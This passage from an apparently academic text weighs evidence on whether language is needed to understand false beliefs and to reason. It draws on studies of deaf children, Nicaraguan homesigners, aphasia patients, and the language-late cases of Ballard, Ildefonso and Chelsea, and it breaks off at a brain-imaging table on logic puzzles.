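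To find out when children master these sentences, experimenters tell a child that a woman said she found her slipper, then show that it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman said she found, three-year-olds consistently answer "a mouse", although they have just heard the right answer. Four- and five-year-olds say "slipper". Three-year-olds do better with clauses that can't be true or false. When they hear that Anna told a boy to play in the garden but he went to sleep, they correctly answer that she told him to play. When they hear instead that Anna said he was playing, they answer that she said he was sleeping.

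Josef Perner and colleagues objected that children struggle with beliefs rather than grammar. German uses the same complement clause after "wants" and "thinks", yet German children understand the sentences with "wants" first. De Villiers replied that children find "Does Mom think that Bella should wash the dog?" easier than "Does Mom think Bella washed the dog?", although both use the verb "think". This reply isn't decisive, because thinking that Bella should wash the dog is much like wanting her to.

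The main rival view is that children learn about beliefs from conversation. People explain why someone went to the wrong place, argue about what happened and tease each other about mistakes. Complement clauses are useful for all this, but on the rival view children learn about beliefs from the information in the conversation. The two views also differ about adults. In *With Language in Mind* (2021), de Villiers accepts that if children learn a theory of other minds from conversation, adults who already know the theory wouldn't need language to apply it. But if people represent false beliefs by means of sentences, adults might need sentences every time they think about a false belief.

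### Language scores and training

Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack (2007) combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven. Children with better language did better on false-belief tasks even after controlling for age, and early language predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language. According to de Villiers and de Villiers, the strength of the relationship varied with the language test. Vocabulary accounted for 12% of the variation in false-belief scores, general language for 27%, grammar for 29% and memory for complement clauses for 44%.

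The last figure seems to favour complement clauses, but it comes from relatively few studies, and the test for these clauses closely resembles a false-belief task. In both, a child has to answer with what someone else said or thought instead of the truth, so a child who can't hold back the truth will fail both.

A later meta-analysis by Jeffrey Farrar and colleagues covered 18 studies that had measured both complement clauses and general language. In ten, general language was the better predictor of false-belief understanding. De Villiers and de Villiers point out that six of those ten involved children learning Cantonese or Korean, in which the choice of verb can show whether a belief is true or false. Cantonese also has almost no visible marking of complement clauses. This may explain why the clauses predicted so little in those studies. But if Cantonese-speaking children can learn about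 false belief with so little marking, the grammar that English-speaking children learn can't be the only way to learn about it.

De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children at American preschools, most of them from low-income families, from an average age of about four and a half to just over five. At the start, vocabulary, understanding of complement clauses and the ability to hold back a response were all related to false-belief scores. By the end of the school year, understanding of complement clauses made the largest direct contribution to those scores. The study's size makes this better evidence than most earlier correlations, but a correlation over time could still be due to an unmeasured factor.

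Training experiments can show causation more directly. Five earlier experiments had found some benefit from teaching children complement clauses, but all five used such clauses in the false-belief questions, so the children may simply have learned to understand the questions. Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues therefore kept complement clauses out of the test in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?* They randomly assigned 76 English-speaking three-year-olds to three groups. All three groups did the same activities about mistakes and disagreements in eight sessions over four weeks. The adults talked about these activities in simple clauses with one group, in first-person sentences like "I thought the book was in the drawer" with another, and in third-person sentences about what "she" or "he" thought with the last.

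Children who heard the "I thought" sentences improved significantly more at false-belief reasoning than those who heard simple clauses. Children who heard complement sentences about other people did not, but their improvement also did not differ significantly from that of the "I thought" group. Earlier research had suggested that sentences about other people would help more, because young children often use "I think" just to mean "maybe".

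This is good evidence that complement clauses help, but it doesn't show that children need them. In one of the earlier experiments, by Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg, children also improved after direct training on false beliefs. In another, with Mandarin-speaking children, some improved at false-belief tasks without getting better at complement clauses. All the children could already talk before the training, so the experiments can't show what would happen to a child with hardly any language.

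### Deaf children with and without early language

Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal (1995) gave a false-belief task to 26 deaf Australian children, aged 8 to 13, whose nonverbal intelligence was in the typical range. An interpreter used signs and speech together, and the story was acted out with toys. As Meristo and Surian (2025) report in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, only 35% of the children passed both versions of the task, which most hearing children pass by age five. Twenty-four of the 26 had hearing parents. The other two had deaf parents who signed, and both did well.

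Peterson and Siegal followed this up with a study of 59 deaf children. Those from hearing families who had learned to sign late, at an average age of nine when tested, passed an average of 1.44 of three false-belief tasks. Those who had grown up with a signer at home, whose average age was ten, passed 2.73, and hearing children aged four and a half passed 2.52. Teachers rated the late signers' current language about as highly as that of the children who had grown up with a signer, so difficulty following the questions probably doesn't fully explain the late signers' lower scores.

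Deaf children of signing parents are a control for deafness itself. They can't overhear speech or hear tone of voice any better than other deaf children, but they have a full language from birth. If deafness caused the delay, they should show it too. The comparison isn't perfect, because parents who sign also find it easier to comfort, play with and teach their deaf children. Illness is also more likely to be the cause of deafness in children of hearing parents, and it can affect the brain in other ways.

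Brenda Schick, Jill and Peter de Villiers, and colleagues (2007) made the same comparison with 176 deaf children aged roughly four to eight. Those with deaf parents did as well as 42 hearing children of similar ages, but those with hearing parents did worse, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English. Both vocabulary and understanding of complement clauses predicted success, even on tasks that required very little language. That result makes it less likely that the children who failed understood false beliefs but not the questions.

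Signing from birth isn't always enough for deaf children to understand other people's minds as well as hearing children do. Marek Meristo and colleagues gave 61 deaf children in Estonia and Sweden, with an average age of about 12, eight tasks about beliefs, emotions and social misunderstandings. Among children who had signed from birth, those at schools that taught in both sign and speech got 82% of the tasks right, the same as hearing children. Those at schools that taught through speech and lip-reading got 56%, no better than late signers. Both groups had learned a complete sign language at home, so both should have known the sentence structure that de Villiers considers important. The difference fits the conversation view better, since children at the speech-only schools would have had fewer people to talk to easily for much of the day. But families were not assigned to schools at random,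 and some groups had only 11 to 13 children.

Understanding false belief may also develop separately from deception. De Villiers and de Villiers describe a study in which deaf children learning spoken language did as well as hearing children in games of deception but worse on false-belief tasks. The ability to hold back a response best predicted success in the games, while language best predicted false-belief scores. Like the research on children's lies, this suggests that simple deception doesn't require attributing a false belief.

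### Signers and homesigners in Nicaragua

Most deaf Nicaraguans grew up without a sign language until the late 1970s, when a new school in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on Spanish, but the children invented a sign language in the playground. Later groups learned it from them and expanded it. The first group had few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking.

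In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the first two cohorts of Nicaraguan Sign Language signers on a picture-based false-belief task that used few words. First-cohort signers, who were adults, used few signs for mental states and mostly failed the task, while the younger second cohort did better. When the signers were tested again about two years later, those whose language had developed had also improved at the task. Pyers and Senghas concluded that language promotes false-belief understanding in a way that social experience alone does not.

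The comparison is striking because the older group had more experience with people. The improvement over two years is harder to interpret. Learning new signs that refer to thinking may have made signers better at reasoning about beliefs, but signers who became interested in other people's mistakes would also have had more reason to use those signs.

Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl (2006) studied how the age at which people learned to sign affected their understanding of false belief. They asked 22 Nicaraguan signers to choose a picture of what a character was thinking. For example, a boy thinks he has caught a fish, but there is an old boot on his hook. Ten of the 11 who had learned to sign before the age of ten passed, compared with four of the 11 who had learned after twelve. The two groups told stories of similar grammatical complexity, so differences in their current language probably don't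 explain the result. However, the four late learners who passed had gone without a sign language for their whole childhood, so starting late doesn't make understanding false belief impossible.

All these people had eventually joined a signing community. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four Nicaraguan adults who had never joined one. These homesigners had each invented gestures to communicate with their hearing families. They worked, had friends and showed no sign of a social disability. The study compared them with first-cohort signers, who had joined the signing community by the age of five, and with hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling.

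The procedure let participants experience a false belief for themselves:

1. The participant chooses the best of three plates, holding one, two and four cookies.
2. The participant picks the plate of four, tries one and discovers that they are fake.
3. A newcomer who hasn't seen any of this arrives.
4. The participant predicts which plate the newcomer will choose, and wins a little money for a correct prediction.

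The right prediction is the plate of four. A second test used a matchbox that contained a key. The participant had to predict whether a newcomer would match the box with something to light, such as a candle, or with a lock.

| Group | Ages | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 26–35 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 35–45 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
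| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 19–56 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners weren't guessing, because they always predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, choosing the plate of two real cookies or the lock, much as three-year-olds do in the standard task. They also had no trouble working out what another person could see. When an experimenter photographed a toy duck and then replaced it with a truck, they all knew that the photograph would show the duck, so they could keep in mind how things used to be. But this test doesn't require understanding that anyone is mistaken, because the photograph is an accurate record of an earlier moment.

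The study included only four homesigners, too few to support a firm conclusion. Four of the 12 homesigners and Spanish speakers passed the cookie test, and all four were Spanish speakers. If language made no difference, there would be a 14% chance of all four being Spanish speakers. A more serious problem is that half of the Spanish speakers failed. It is hard to believe that adults who have talked with other people all their lives don't know that someone can be fooled by a fake cookie. The test must sometimes miss an understanding that people have, and it may have missed it in the homesigners too. Gagne and Coppola also acknowledge that the experimenters could hear, and that deaf people often find that hearing people know things that deaf people don't. The homesigners may have assumed that the newcomer somehow knew about the cookies.

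Five of the six first-cohort signers had taken the same tests about ten years earlier and had not improved since. This counts against the idea that learning new signs soon improves reasoning about beliefs, though the picture task that Pyers and Senghas used may have been easier.

Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, gave the same tests to 35 deaf people in Peru, aged 6 to 22, with zero to 16 years of language experience. Seven passed the cookie test and 11 passed the matchbox test. Those who were older and had more language experience were more likely to pass the cookie test, but language experience did not predict success on the matchbox test. If the tests depended mainly on language, language experience should have predicted success on both.

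In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2023) doubts that such tests show a real deficit. Homesigners make sure that others are looking before they gesture, and repeat or change a gesture if the other person hasn't understood. They seem to keep track of what their listeners know. Begby argues that researchers should give this everyday evidence more weight than a score on one unusual task.

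Begby is right that these people understand a great deal about other minds. But noticing that a listener hasn't understood doesn't require attributing a false belief to them, and neither does a chimpanzee's knowledge that a rival hasn't seen some food. When Morgan and Kegl's late learners retold a silent cartoon, they mentioned various mental states but often left out that a character didn't know something or was deceiving someone. This suggests that they had difficulty with particular kinds of mental state, and the evidence comes from their own storytelling rather than a false-belief task.

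### Infants who can hear and infants who can't

If infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, people don't need complement clauses to learn about them. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) reported evidence of such understanding in 15-month-olds. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, then saw events that gave her either a true or a false belief about where it was. She then reached into one box and paused. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected to find the toy, whether or not it was there.

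Many laboratories have since failed to repeat findings of this kind, and de Villiers and de Villiers suspect that many more failures remain unpublished. As with the ape films, an infant might also pass by simply remembering where someone last saw an object. ManyBabies, a large collaboration of infant laboratories, chose to start with the more basic question of whether toddlers expect different actions from someone who knows where a thing is and someone who doesn't. This was sensible, because there is little point in testing for false belief with a method that may not detect even this. For now, the infant studies are too uncertain to show that children understand false belief without language.

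Meristo and colleagues used a similar method with ten Swedish toddlers who had moderate to profound hearing loss and ten who could hear, all around two years old. In a silent cartoon, a cat chases a mouse through a forked tunnel, and the mouse hides in a box at one of the exits. While the cat is away, the mouse moves to the box at the other exit. When the cat returned and entered the tunnel, all ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat should expect the mouse, but none of the toddlers with hearing loss did. When the cat had seen the mouse's final hiding place, eight of the ten toddlers in each group looked first at the correct exit.

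If this result held up, it would suggest that early communication helps children in some way that doesn't depend on mastering complement clauses. The wording of the task can't explain the difference between the groups, because the toddlers didn't have to understand a question. And two-year-olds who can hear don't yet use complement clauses, as in "She thinks the box is empty," to talk about other people's mistakes.

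In a later study with the same kind of film, nine deaf children who had signed with their deaf parents from birth did about as well as hearing children, while 13 deaf children with cochlear implants did no better than chance. Meristo and colleagues found that eight other children with implants passed a spoken false-belief task but not the silent film. This result is hard to explain if the film measures a simpler form of the same understanding. Meristo and Surian note that all research using this method with deaf children comes from one group. The perfect split between ten toddlers and ten others in the earlier study is also surprising for a method that has been so unreliable in other studies, so another laboratory needs to repeat it.

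### Adults who lose their language

Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) described S.A., a man with aphasia so severe that he could hardly understand or produce sentences, though he still knew many single words. He passed tests of false belief. Ian Apperly and colleagues (2006) found that P.H., a patient with severe difficulties with grammar, did well on nonverbal false-belief tasks, including ones about what one person thinks another person believes.

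If people had to form a sentence such as "She thinks he thinks the box is empty" to reason about false beliefs, P.H. should have failed. De Villiers notes that some researchers question these cases, and P.H. may have had more grammar left than the tests detected. But P.H. would have needed quite a lot of grammar to form a sentence with one complement clause inside another. De Villiers accepts that people may need language to develop an understanding of false belief but later use language only as an optional tool.

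Some people with aphasia have trouble with false belief. The Boston University Center for Brain Recovery's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia* describes 44 people who did two nonverbal tasks. In the first, participants didn't know where an object was and had to work it out from what someone else believed. In the second, they knew where it was and had to set that knowledge aside. Twenty-two percent were impaired on the first task and 36% on the second.

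The severity of their aphasia was not significantly related to their scores. In an exploratory analysis, people with more signs of disease in the brain's small blood vessels seemed to do worse, so broader brain damage may explain the problem. Most of these people had only mild aphasia, so the study is a poor test of what happens when someone loses nearly all their language. The cases of S.A. and P.H. are more informative about that.

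### Healthy adults who are busy talking

Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers (2007) tested whether healthy adults use language to think about false beliefs. The adults repeated speech as they heard it (shadowing) while watching silent videos, then chose the right ending for each video. They couldn't reliably choose the right ending when a character had a false belief, but they could when the belief was true. Tapping out a rhythm instead of shadowing did not cause the same problem.

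James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe (2012) suspected that the tapping had been too easy. When they made a rhythm task as demanding as shadowing, it disrupted false-belief reasoning just as much. Baudouin Forgeot d'Arc and Franck Ramus (2011) had 58 adults shadow speech while watching cartoons about beliefs, goals and physical causes. Shadowing made them somewhat worse overall, but it did not impair reasoning about beliefs more than reasoning about goals or physical causes, and they could still tell what the characters believed.

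Shadowing affected people more in some of these experiments than in others, but the results make sense if following a false belief takes effort and shadowing uses up attention. De Villiers reports that repeating "bababa" or a string of digits has no effect, as we would expect if only demanding tasks interfere. English speakers who shadowed Swahili did as badly as those who shadowed English. De Villiers takes this to show that the meaning of the speech wasn't what distracted them. But people who don't know Swahili can't understand its grammar either, so it is hard to see how repeating it would occupy the system they use to form complement clauses.

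Researchers can use brain imaging to look for language use without distracting participants. Cory Shain and colleagues (2023) examined scans from 151 people to see whether the brain's language areas respond when people think about others' beliefs. The areas were more active when people read stories about false beliefs than when they read control stories. But the difference was largely due to the wording of the stories, and it disappeared when people watched a film without words. Together with the cases of aphasia, these results make it very unlikely that adults need language while they reason about false beliefs. This evidence also counts against Bermúdez, unless he limits his claim to conscious attributions of belief.

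### What kind of need is left?

It is still plausible that people need language to learn about false belief. Deaf children with little early language are often years behind in understanding it, and deafness itself isn't the cause, because deaf children of signing parents don't show the same delay. But the evidence for a delay is much stronger than the evidence that nobody could learn about false belief without language, which rests largely on four homesigners and a test that many fluent speakers also failed. Complement clauses, conversation and direct teaching all seem to help, but the evidence doesn't show that complement clauses are essential.

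The Nicaraguan case is the closest thing to a test of whether a community needs language to develop the concept of false belief. The first cohort of signers had few ways to talk about beliefs, while later cohorts had more signs for mental states and scored better on false-belief tests. What people learn about minds may therefore depend partly on what their community has developed ways to express. But the first person to use each of those signs could not have learned it from another signer, and presumably had some idea of what they wanted to express. These people did, however, already have a language and live among hearing people who talked about beliefs every day.

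## How do people reason who grew up without a language?

Melville Ballard, a deaf teacher in nineteenth-century Washington, remembered asking himself "How came the world into being?" when he was about eight, before he had any words for the question. He had lost his hearing in infancy, and until he started school at nearly eleven, he communicated with his family through gestures and mime, mostly about household matters. His father often took him along on business trips, because the boy could learn about the world only by looking at it. Ballard began to ask himself the question during these rides.

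William James quotes Ballard at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). On one ride, Ballard passed a large old stump and wondered whether the first man had risen out of it. He dismissed the idea as absurd after reasoning that the stump was all that remained of a tree, which must have grown out of the ground like the little trees nearby. He already knew that people come from parents and plants from seeds, so he wanted to know what came before the first of each. Eventually he decided the subject was too great for his mind and gave it up, but he kept coming back to it.

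If Ballard's memory is accurate, he reasoned for years about something of no practical use to him. His thoughts about the stump might all have been first-order, about men and trees. But deciding that a question is beyond one's own understanding involves thinking about one's own thinking, which Bermúdez says requires language.

James concludes that it makes little difference whether people think in words, pictures or sensations of touch, as long as they reach the same conclusion. He says that a deaf man's thinking can be as effective and rational as that of someone who uses words. Ballard's memories don't fully support this. As a boy, he thought that the sun went into a hole in the west and returned through a tube in the earth. After seeing a map of the two hemispheres, he inferred that the earth was two immense disks. These were reasonable guesses for a child whom nobody could correct, but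 they show how a lack of information can look like poor reasoning.

### Can anyone put a wordless thought into words years later?

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses Ballard in section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he wants to ask whether Ballard is sure he has correctly translated his wordless thought into words. Wittgenstein calls such recollections a "queer memory phenomenon" and says he doesn't know what they show about Ballard's past, but he doesn't accuse Ballard of lying or misremembering.

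We can check that "Es regnet" translates as "It's raining" because German speakers say the first when it rains and English speakers say the second. Nobody, not even Ballard, can compare his sentence with his wordless thought in this way. His recollections appeared in print around 1881, more than thirty years after the rides, and by then he had plenty of practice with questions about the origin of the universe. He could have felt awe at the scenery as a boy and later sincerely remembered the feeling as a question.

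Wittgenstein doesn't rule out wordless thought. In section 330, he says that someone taking measurements might act in a way that would lead an onlooker to credit him with a thought he never put into words. Some of Ballard's memories are also about things he did in front of other people. When his mother pointed to the sky and tried to tell him about a being up there, he asked her whether it was the sun, the moon or one of the stars. His mother also remembered him asking about a dead uncle who seemed to be asleep, and later told him how she had tried to answer.

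These exchanges are strong evidence that Ballard wondered about things beyond his daily life before he went to school, though they don't confirm that he wondered how the universe began. His childish mistakes also make his account more credible, since no teacher would have taught him that the sun travels through a tube.

Melville Ballard could ask his mother whether a being in the sky was the moon, so he already had a useful way of communicating. According to WRLC's short biographical record *Ballard, Melville*, a fall deafened him when he was one and a half. He had therefore heard speech for longer than the phrase "in infancy" suggests, and most hearing children of that age understand many words. His case is at best evidence about a child with very little language.

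Max Müller, a contemporary of James, held that thought and speech are inseparable. But James points out that Müller counted any kind of symbol as speech, including mental images. On that definition, Ballard was speaking to himself whenever he pictured the stump, so no deaf child could be a counterexample to Müller's claim.

### A man who learned at 27 that things have names

In the late 1970s, a sign language interpreter named Susan Schaller met a deaf man in a Los Angeles classroom. She calls him Ildefonso in her later book about him, *A Man Without Words*. *Life without language* (Neuroanthropology, 2010) reports that he was a Mexican immigrant whose hearing parents couldn't teach him to sign, and that adults without a language may be less rare than people think.

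Schaller tells the story in Radiolab's *Words* (2010). Ildefonso treated every sign as a movement to copy or an order to obey. When she signed "Hello, my name is Susan", he signed it back. When she made the sign for "book", which looks like opening a book, he picked one up and opened it.

After weeks of this, Schaller began to ignore Ildefonso and teach an imaginary student in an empty chair. She held up a picture of a cat, mimed stroking one and made the sign. Then she moved to the other chair and played a student who had just understood. She did this for days while Ildefonso watched, often looking bored. Suddenly he sat up and looked around the room. He slapped the table and looked at her until she signed "table", then pointed at the door and the clock to get their signs. Then he burst into tears.

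Schaller describes this as the moment when Ildefonso realised that everything has a name. The wording is hers, since he had no words for the idea, but it fits his behaviour well. He asked for the sign for a door, which he would have had no reason to do if he had just wanted to copy her. If he understood that signs stand for things, he was capable of metarepresentation. He needed a patient teacher to learn what signs were for, but he learned it before he had a language.

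Schaller also reports that before he met her, he didn't know that sound existed. He saw mouths moving and people responding, assumed that everyone else worked things out by sight, and concluded that he must be stupid. This would be striking reasoning for someone without language, because he was comparing his own understanding with other people's and looking for an explanation. But he could have told her about it only after learning to sign, so Wittgenstein's question applies here too.

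Stories like these are useful mainly for suggesting what to test. Nobody tested Ballard or Ildefonso before they learned a language, so we can't tell from their stories how well they reasoned then compared with other people. Such stories also come from an unusual group, because a person who never learns a language can't write about what it was like. Ballard even became the first graduate of what is now Gallaudet University.

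### Chelsea

Researchers tested a woman they call Chelsea, who had no language until she was 32. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) describes her in its second experiment. She was born with a severe to profound hearing loss and grew up in a rural area where nobody treated it. She sat, crawled and walked at the usual ages. She lived with her parents and six siblings, did chores and looked after the younger children. Her family communicated with her by pointing, gesturing and miming, but home visits and videotapes revealed no established system of homesigns.

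At 32, Chelsea got hearing aids and began lessons in spoken English and in a signed form of English. Her brain scans were normal. She learned many words but hardly any grammar, and produced sentences like "They are buy the grapes." Between ages 32 and 41, she took a set of tests several times. None of the tests required her to speak. The results below are relative to the norm for her age.

| Test | What Chelsea had to do | Result |
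|---|---|---|
| Picture completion | Point to what is missing from a drawing | Average to high average |
| Block design | Arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern | Average to high average |
| Object assembly | Put together jigsaw puzzles | Average to high average |
| Digit-symbol | Quickly write the symbol that goes with each number | Impaired at first, average by the end |
| Picture arrangement | Put pictures in order so that they tell a story | Impaired every time |
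| Raven's matrices | Choose the piece that completes a pattern or sequence | Impaired every time |

Raven's matrices contain two kinds of problem. In the easier kind, a continuous pattern has a gap, like a hole in striped wallpaper, and the right piece matches what surrounds the gap. Chelsea solved all of these. The harder kind requires relational reasoning. For example, the top row might show a large black square and then a small black square, while the bottom row shows a large white circle and then a gap. To choose the small white circle, a person has to notice how the top row changes and apply the same change to the bottom row. Chelsea solved only 20% of these problems, and guessing among the six possible answers would give about 17%.

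She probably understood what to do. She solved the first picture arrangement problem, and on later ones she finished with time to spare but put the pictures in the wrong order. Her success with blocks and jigsaws shows that she could see well, concentrate and cope with being tested. Baldo and colleagues conclude that her limited language may partly explain her difficulty with reasoning.

### Could schooling explain Chelsea's results?

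Chelsea had never been to school either. Baldo and colleagues reply that if a lack of education explained her low scores, she should have done badly on all the tests. But school doesn't prepare people equally well for every test. Someone can learn to fit objects together by doing household jobs, whereas sorting drawings into a story is easier for someone who grew up with picture books and comic strips. Average scores on Raven's matrices rose steeply in many countries during the twentieth century, faster than scores on most other tests. Something in people's upbringing must affect their Raven's scores, and schooling is a likely candidate.

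Chelsea's results show that experience can matter a great deal. She was impaired at first on the digit-symbol test, which requires fast writing, because she wasn't used to a pencil, but her score was average by the last session. Her picture arrangement scores never improved in this way, so unfamiliarity with the materials probably doesn't fully explain them, though taking a test a few more times doesn't give someone the experience that years of school would.

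Baldo and colleagues also tested Chelsea's parents and two of her sisters. Her mother had left school after sixth grade and her father after ninth, but all four relatives scored in the normal range on picture arrangement and on a harder version of Raven's matrices. This makes it less likely that Chelsea's difficulties came from her genes or from growing up in a poor rural home. But all four had gone to school, her sisters for twelve and thirteen years. They differed from Chelsea in both education and language, so we can't tell which of the two made the difference. Hearing adults who never went to school, like those Gagne and Coppola tested alongside homesigners in Nicaragua, would be a better comparison.

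Illness is another possible cause. Chelsea's mother had a type of viral infection during pregnancy that can cause deafness, and it might also have affected Chelsea's brain in ways that a scan doesn't show.

The tests also didn't measure reasoning entirely without words, since Chelsea was learning English throughout those years. Her vocabulary grew, but her picture arrangement scores stayed low. Perhaps words don't help without grammar, or perhaps learning them from age 32 is too late to help. But we would also expect this result if her difficulty with the task had nothing to do with language.

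Chelsea also took a perspective-taking test. She could point to the picture that matched her own view, but not to the one that matched what the examiner saw from beside her. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that she may not have understood the instruction. The four Nicaraguan homesigners had no trouble working out what another person could see, so growing up without a natural language doesn't generally prevent this. Unlike Chelsea, they had gesture systems of their own, which may have helped, but a comparison of four people with one can't establish that.

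### Hans Furth's deaf participants

In the 1960s, the psychologist Hans Furth studied deaf children to learn how people reason with little language. In one experiment, he had deaf and hearing children learn to choose objects or pictures based on whether they were the same, symmetrical or opposites. The deaf children did as well as the hearing children with sameness and symmetry but worse with opposites. Furth suggested this was because the hearing children already knew the word "opposite". He concluded that language can make it easier to learn a particular concept but isn't necessary for forming concepts in general, a view he developed in *Thinking without Language* (1966). When deaf people did worse, he tended to blame their limited experience and education.

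Baldo and colleagues draw a less optimistic conclusion from this research. They cite Furth's work as evidence that people with delayed language do relatively well on what the psychologist Jean Piaget called concrete operations, such as understanding that water keeps the same volume when poured into a taller glass, but badly on formal operations, such as working systematically through a set of abstract possibilities. They say that Chelsea showed the same pattern.

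Neither conclusion is secure, because many deaf people who knew little English could sign. Schools that taught only through speech often discouraged signing, but children signed to each other. A deaf teenager who solved a problem may have had a complete language that the researchers didn't count, and one who failed may have spent their school years trying to lip-read lessons they couldn't follow. Furth's results are good evidence that people don't need *spoken* language to form concepts, but hardly anyone who knows a signer would now deny that.

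### Do homesigners have a language?

Homesigners are a better test than deaf people in general because they have no access to a natural language. But they aren't wholly without language. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have shown that deaf children who invent homesigns use stable gestures for objects and actions and combine them in a consistent order. The children's gestures are often more systematic than those of their hearing parents, so the children can't simply have copied their parents.

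A homesigner who reasons well may be using homesigns to do it, as a hearing person might use inner speech, so the success shows only that reasoning well doesn't require a community's language. A homesigner who fails may lack something that natural languages usually provide, such as a standard set of words for a particular subject. Some homesigners' difficulty with exact numbers may be an example.

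Dedre Gentner and colleagues (2013) looked for such a gap in spatial reasoning. They studied deaf children in Istanbul who couldn't hear speech and whose hearing parents didn't sign. The children's homesigns didn't express spatial relations, such as one thing being on top of another. The researchers then gave a second group of homesigners a task that required matching positions in two similar arrangements. For example, a child who sees a card on the middle level of one box has to look on the middle level of the other. The homesigners did worse than hearing Turkish children who had done equally well on a different cognitive task.

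*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* cites this result as part of the evidence that language transforms human thought. The matching makes a general delay an unlikely explanation. The homesigners more likely lacked something specific to spatial relations. That could be words like "top" and "middle", but homesigners also miss thousands of occasions when an adult would have drawn their attention to a position, such as by telling them to look on the bottom shelf or put a cup under the tap. The gestures and the reasoning were measured in different groups of children, so the study can't show whether the individuals with the fewest spatial gestures reasoned worst.

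### Deafness or late language?

Reasoning through a long problem also requires what psychologists call executive function, the abilities to plan, hold information in memory and resist the first answer that comes to mind. Deaf children often have difficulty with these abilities. Some researchers have attributed this to the lack of sound, since hearing might, for instance, teach a child to follow events over time. Another possible explanation is that many deaf children learned a language late.

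Matthew Hall and colleagues (2018) compared the two explanations in 116 children aged five to twelve. Some could hear, some were deaf and had signed from birth, and some were deaf and had cochlear implants but had lacked full access to a language before getting them. The parents' answers to questionnaires suggested that early access to language mattered more than early access to sound. If the lack of sound were to blame, the signers should have had the most trouble, because they had heard the least. The children's scores on tests of executive function showed the same pattern as the parents' answers, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

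This is fairly good evidence that deafness itself doesn't cause the problems, but weaker evidence that late language does. Parents who sign may judge their deaf children's behaviour differently from parents who don't, and easier communication at home may again explain part of the difference. The children with implants had learned at least some language by the time of the study, so we can't tell from their results how someone like Chelsea would plan or control herself.

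### Separating language from everything that comes with it

Researchers can control for deafness by testing deaf children of signing parents, and for a lack of schooling by testing hearing adults who never went to school. But they can't control for a lack of conversation, because conversation happens in language and no comparison group could have had a normal amount of one without the other.

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by giving everyone the same information. For example, they could teach homesigners and unschooled hearing adults to use an unfamiliar machine by demonstration alone, then let them discover that one of its gauges is unreliable. Nobody in either group would know about the gauge from school or gossip. Those who rechecked only the decisions they had based on that gauge would be doing something close to what Ana did with her timetable. Raven's matrices and picture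 stories don't test this. A person can find the missing piece of a pattern without considering their reasons for any belief, so even if language explains all of Chelsea's low scores, we can't tell from them whether she could have found a mistake in her own reasoning.

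## Do adults need language while they reason?

Chelsea did badly on some reasoning tests, perhaps because she lacked words to think with during the tests, or perhaps because she had missed years of learning that other people get through language. Adults who grew up with a language have had that learning. If they can still reason after losing most of their language, or if the language areas of a healthy adult's brain show little activity while that person solves a puzzle, people don't need language during the reasoning itself.

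Fedorenko and colleagues cite many cases of people with severe aphasia who could do arithmetic, plan ahead, work out causes and understand what others believe. They also cite brain scans in which the language areas showed little activity during such tasks. But few studies had looked at abstract logic, where language has often seemed most necessary. So Kean, Fung and colleagues (*Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, 2026) scanned healthy adults while they solved logic puzzles, and also gave similar puzzles to two men with severe aphasia.

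### Finding the language areas

The language network is a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal parts of the brain. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, it responds when people hear language, read it or see it signed, and when they speak or write. It responds to both word meanings and grammar. Nearby areas that plan mouth movements or recognise speech sounds do not respond to meaning.

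Kean and colleagues located the language network separately in each of 29 adults. The participants read sentences and strings of made-up words while a scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises and falls with brain activity. Both kinds of reading take attention, but only sentences have meaning and grammar, so the researchers treated the areas that responded more to sentences as that person's language areas. They then measured how active those areas were during three kinds of puzzle.

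### Rules, syllogisms and patterns

The rule task tested induction, which is reasoning from examples to a general rule. Participants saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out how. For example, 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7. The rule might be to copy the last number to the front, or to write the list backwards and then forwards without repeating the number in the middle. A longer list would distinguish the two rules, because 8, 6, 3 would become 3, 8, 6, 3 under the first and 3, 6, 8, 6, 3 under the second. After eight examples, the experimenters revealed the rule and asked participants to apply it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages separates discovering a rule from reading numbers and typing answers.

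In the syllogisms, which tested deduction, participants read two premises and judged whether a conclusion followed. In an easy problem, the premises were that if a block is large then it is not yellow, and that the block is large; the conclusion was that it is not yellow. A hard problem used the same rule, but the second premise was that the block *is* yellow, and the conclusion was that it is not large. Ana would reason like this if she saw the shop open and concluded that it wasn't Monday. The easy and hard problems use similar sentences, so extra brain activity during the hard ones should come from the logic. Half of the problems used made-up words, such as "tep" and "ag", in place of real ones.

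In the pattern task, participants looked at four geometric designs and chose the one that didn't fit. In the easy version, three of the designs might be identical, so people can spot the odd one at a glance.

The table gives the average response of the language areas, as a percentage change from a resting baseline.

| Comparison | Activity in the easier condition | Extra activity in the harder condition |
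|---|---|---|
| Reading made-up words, then sentences | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| Applying a rule, then discovering one | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Easy syllogisms, then hard ones | 1.94 | −0.04 |
| Easy patterns, then hard ones | −0.22 | 0.15 |

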